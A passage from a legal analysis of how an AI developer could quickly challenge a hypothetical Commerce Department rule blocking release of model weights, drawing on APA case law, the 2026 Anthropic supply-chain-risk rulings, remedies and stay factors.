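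This right usually protects people whom the government singles out, not everyone covered by a general rule, so it would matter more if Commerce sent the company a letter instead of issuing a general rule. Commerce could still point to an exception for urgent cases, which the court illustrated with a 1974 decision on the seizure of a yacht that its owner could have sailed away or hidden. Weights are also easy to move or hide. But Commerce would already have spoken to the company on Monday, so it could send the unclassified findings then and ask for a reply by Wednesday. The reply would also help show that Commerce had considered the alternatives.

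### How often agencies lose

The government lost 192 of the 246 cases in Claussen and Meyer's count for the first Trump administration, which shows that judges do enforce the APA and that many agencies had been careless. But the count is poor evidence of how a security rule would fare, because it covers every kind of agency action without separating out security cases and includes only decisions that somebody thought worth challenging. It also does not show how often challengers won in the first few days, when the AI company would need to win.

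Courts have blocked some security decisions for lack of evidence. In January 2021, the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of the list that now includes DJI. The listing would have barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi. The Pentagon relied mainly on the company's work on 5G and artificial intelligence and on a Chinese state award to its founder. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March. He thought this evidence did not show that the Chinese military controlled a company that sells consumer products. He also doubted the urgency, because the Pentagon had held the power for about twenty years and had hardly used it before the administration's last months. In May he blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company, for similar reasons, and the Pentagon gave up both listings.

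Both cases help the AI company challenge the quality of the government's evidence. They help it less in seeking interim relief, because the government could have listed Xiaomi again the day after winning an appeal.

### The two rulings on Anthropic's designation

In the 2026 litigation over Anthropic, two courts diverged widely on nearly the same facts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

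The Pentagon used two statutes in its supply chain dispute with Anthropic. Section 3252 of title 10 led to an ordinary APA suit in California. Under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a company has 60 days to take its case directly to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that an official wrote one business day after Hegseth had ordered the result. The official warned in it that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has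 installed it, and the government then changed its argument to the risk of sabotaged updates.

Lin also found that Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Judges usually look only at the administrative record, but they may consider other material if there are signs of bad faith. Lin admitted the email as further evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. She held that the government had violated the APA and the First and Fifth Amendments. Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

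On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk that the 2018 Act covers. Judge Rao joined him and Judge Henderson dissented.

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The 2018 Act covers manipulation by "any person", while section 3252 requires an adversary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that the majority's reading gives the Pentagon power over all contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The 2018 Act also allows a shortened procedure for urgent security needs. Lin also had more to review, including Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which the government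 admitted had no basis in the statute.

The wording explains the two courts' views of the evidence less well. Lin's detailed findings are hard to reconcile with "ample support", unless the chance that a vendor will alter a future update is enough support by itself. A statute that refers to "any person" arguably allows that reading, but under it a great many software suppliers would count as a risk.

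On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

In the California case, Lin objected less to speed than to officials announcing a result before assembling the reasons. A three-day record can therefore look credible if Commerce decides only after CAISI makes its finding. The D.C. Circuit's ruling helps Commerce less than it may seem to, because the Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, while the example rule would stop a company from dealing with the public.

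### What a court can order

| Order | What it does | Usual test | Effect on Friday's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Blocks enforcement, usually for up to 14 days | Serious harm before the judge can hold a fuller hearing | The company can publish |
| Stay under 5 U.S.C. 705 | Suspends the rule while the case runs | Likely success, irreparable harm, and the interests of the government and the public | The company can publish, unless the judge sets conditions |
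| Injunction | Forbids officials to enforce the rule against the plaintiff | Similar factors; a permanent one requires the plaintiff to win the case | The company can publish |
| Vacatur | Cancels the rule | The agency has lost, and its errors are serious enough to outweigh the disruption | Anyone can publish |
| Remand without vacatur | Returns the rule to the agency but leaves it in force | The agency has lost, but cancelling the rule would do too much damage | The company must keep waiting |

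In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal judges probably have no power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Several judges had blocked President Trump's order on birthright citizenship nationwide. The Court expressly left open whether judges can vacate a rule for everyone under the APA, which tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. The government has long argued that "set aside" only lets a judge disregard the rule in the case at hand. Trial judges have kept vacating agency actions since *CASA*, as Judge Moss did in *Amica* in March 2026 and Judge Lin did in August.

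The dispute over whether a court's order can protect people who did not sue matters less for model weights than for most rules. An injunction that protected only the developer would let it upload the weights, and anyone could then download them. Limiting relief to the plaintiff would matter more if only the hosting site sued, because an order protecting the site from penalties would not free the developer from the licence requirement.

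The company should fear remand without vacatur most, because it could prove the rule unlawful and still be unable to publish the weights. The D.C. Circuit chose this remedy in *Hesai*, leaving Hesai on the list while the Pentagon gave it a chance to reply. Lin refused to order the same remedy in Anthropic's case. She distinguished cases in which only the procedure was at fault, and noted that five months under a preliminary injunction had done the government no apparent harm.

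The precedent closest to Version B concerns airport body scanners. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2011), the D.C. Circuit held that officials should have taken comments before making the scanners a standard part of screening. The court let screeners keep using them because removing them would disrupt an essential security operation. The final rule came out in 2016, almost five years later.

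If the missing comment period were Version B's only defect, Commerce would ask for the same treatment. The company could answer that the D.C. Circuit normally vacates rules issued without comment, and that leaving such rules in force rewards agencies for skipping that step. If that argument fails, the company should ask the judge to set a date on which the rule lapses unless Commerce has replaced it.

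### The stay factors and the example rule

A judge deciding whether to grant a stay considers the four factors the Supreme Court listed in *Nken v. Holder* (2009): whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and where the public interest lies. The last two merge when the government is the defendant.

The factors can favour the government even when a court has not decided who is likely to win. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's first request to suspend the designation, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The three judges agreed that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and that its financial losses counted as irreparable, because it could not recover them from the government. But they did not decide whether it was likely to win. They weighed a "relatively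 contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military suppliers during an active conflict, and found that the balance favoured the government. A California judge had blocked the parallel designation two weeks earlier.

Commerce would make the same comparison. It would also make the point the Fifth Circuit relied on in the gun file case, that nobody can undo the effects of a wrongly granted stay, whereas a company wrongly refused one loses time and money.

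Under a formula from a 1986 appeals court opinion by Judge Richard Posner, a judge should grant interim relief if the challenger's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm it would suffer without relief, exceeds the government's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm relief would do. Suppose the company has an 80% chance of winning and the delay would cost it $50 million. Its side of the comparison is $40 million. Suppose also that criminals might use the published model to cause $10 billion in damage. If the release adds 1% to the chance of such an attack, the expected damage is $100 million. The government has a 20% chance of winning, so its side is $20 million and the company gets its stay. If the release adds 5%, the government's side is $100 million and the company loses, despite its much stronger legal case. Few judges calculate like this, and nobody could supply reliable figures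 in three days, but many judges reason in roughly this way.

Commerce could make the same argument on every later day, so the company should ask the judge to count the harm over the whole lawsuit. Anthropic's case in Washington took 200 days from petition to judgment, even though the court had expedited it. A careful version of the rule would last only 180 days, so it might expire before the company got a ruling.

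The company could also cite cases in which the Supreme Court gave relief despite an irreversible danger. In *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Court suspended the vaccine rule even though the government had estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives. The Court said that weighing those lives against the costs was not its role. In the eviction case, it said that agencies may not act unlawfully "even in pursuit of desirable ends". Both rulings depended on limits to the agency's power. The company would therefore do better to lead with its argument that the statute does not cover domestic publication than with the missing comment period, because a judge could leave the rule in force while Commerce corrected that error.

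Courts have ruled both ways on whether to block publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although nobody could have withdrawn the articles afterwards. In 1979 a Wisconsin judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped that case six months later, after others had published similar information. If weights count as speech, the company would have a stronger claim to irreparable harm than Anthropic had, because the example rule directly forbids publication, while the D.C. Circuit found no sign that the designation had stopped Anthropic from speaking.

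Section 705 allows a stay "on such conditions as may be required", so a judge can order something between a full release and a full ban. For example, the judge could let the company give the weights to named American hospitals and software makers that promise not to pass them on, and keep the rest of the rule in force for two weeks. The weights could still leak, so Commerce would want a short list of recipients.

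The company could make that easier by offering to postpone the public release for the same two weeks in return for a quick ruling on Commerce's power. Judge Moss decided *Amica* ten days after the suit began, and this question is also mostly legal. If the company won, the government would ask for a pause while it appealed. Lin refused a seven-day pause in August because the government had already been under her preliminary injunction for months. A judge in the AI case would almost certainly grant one, because otherwise the company could make the appeal moot by uploading the weights.
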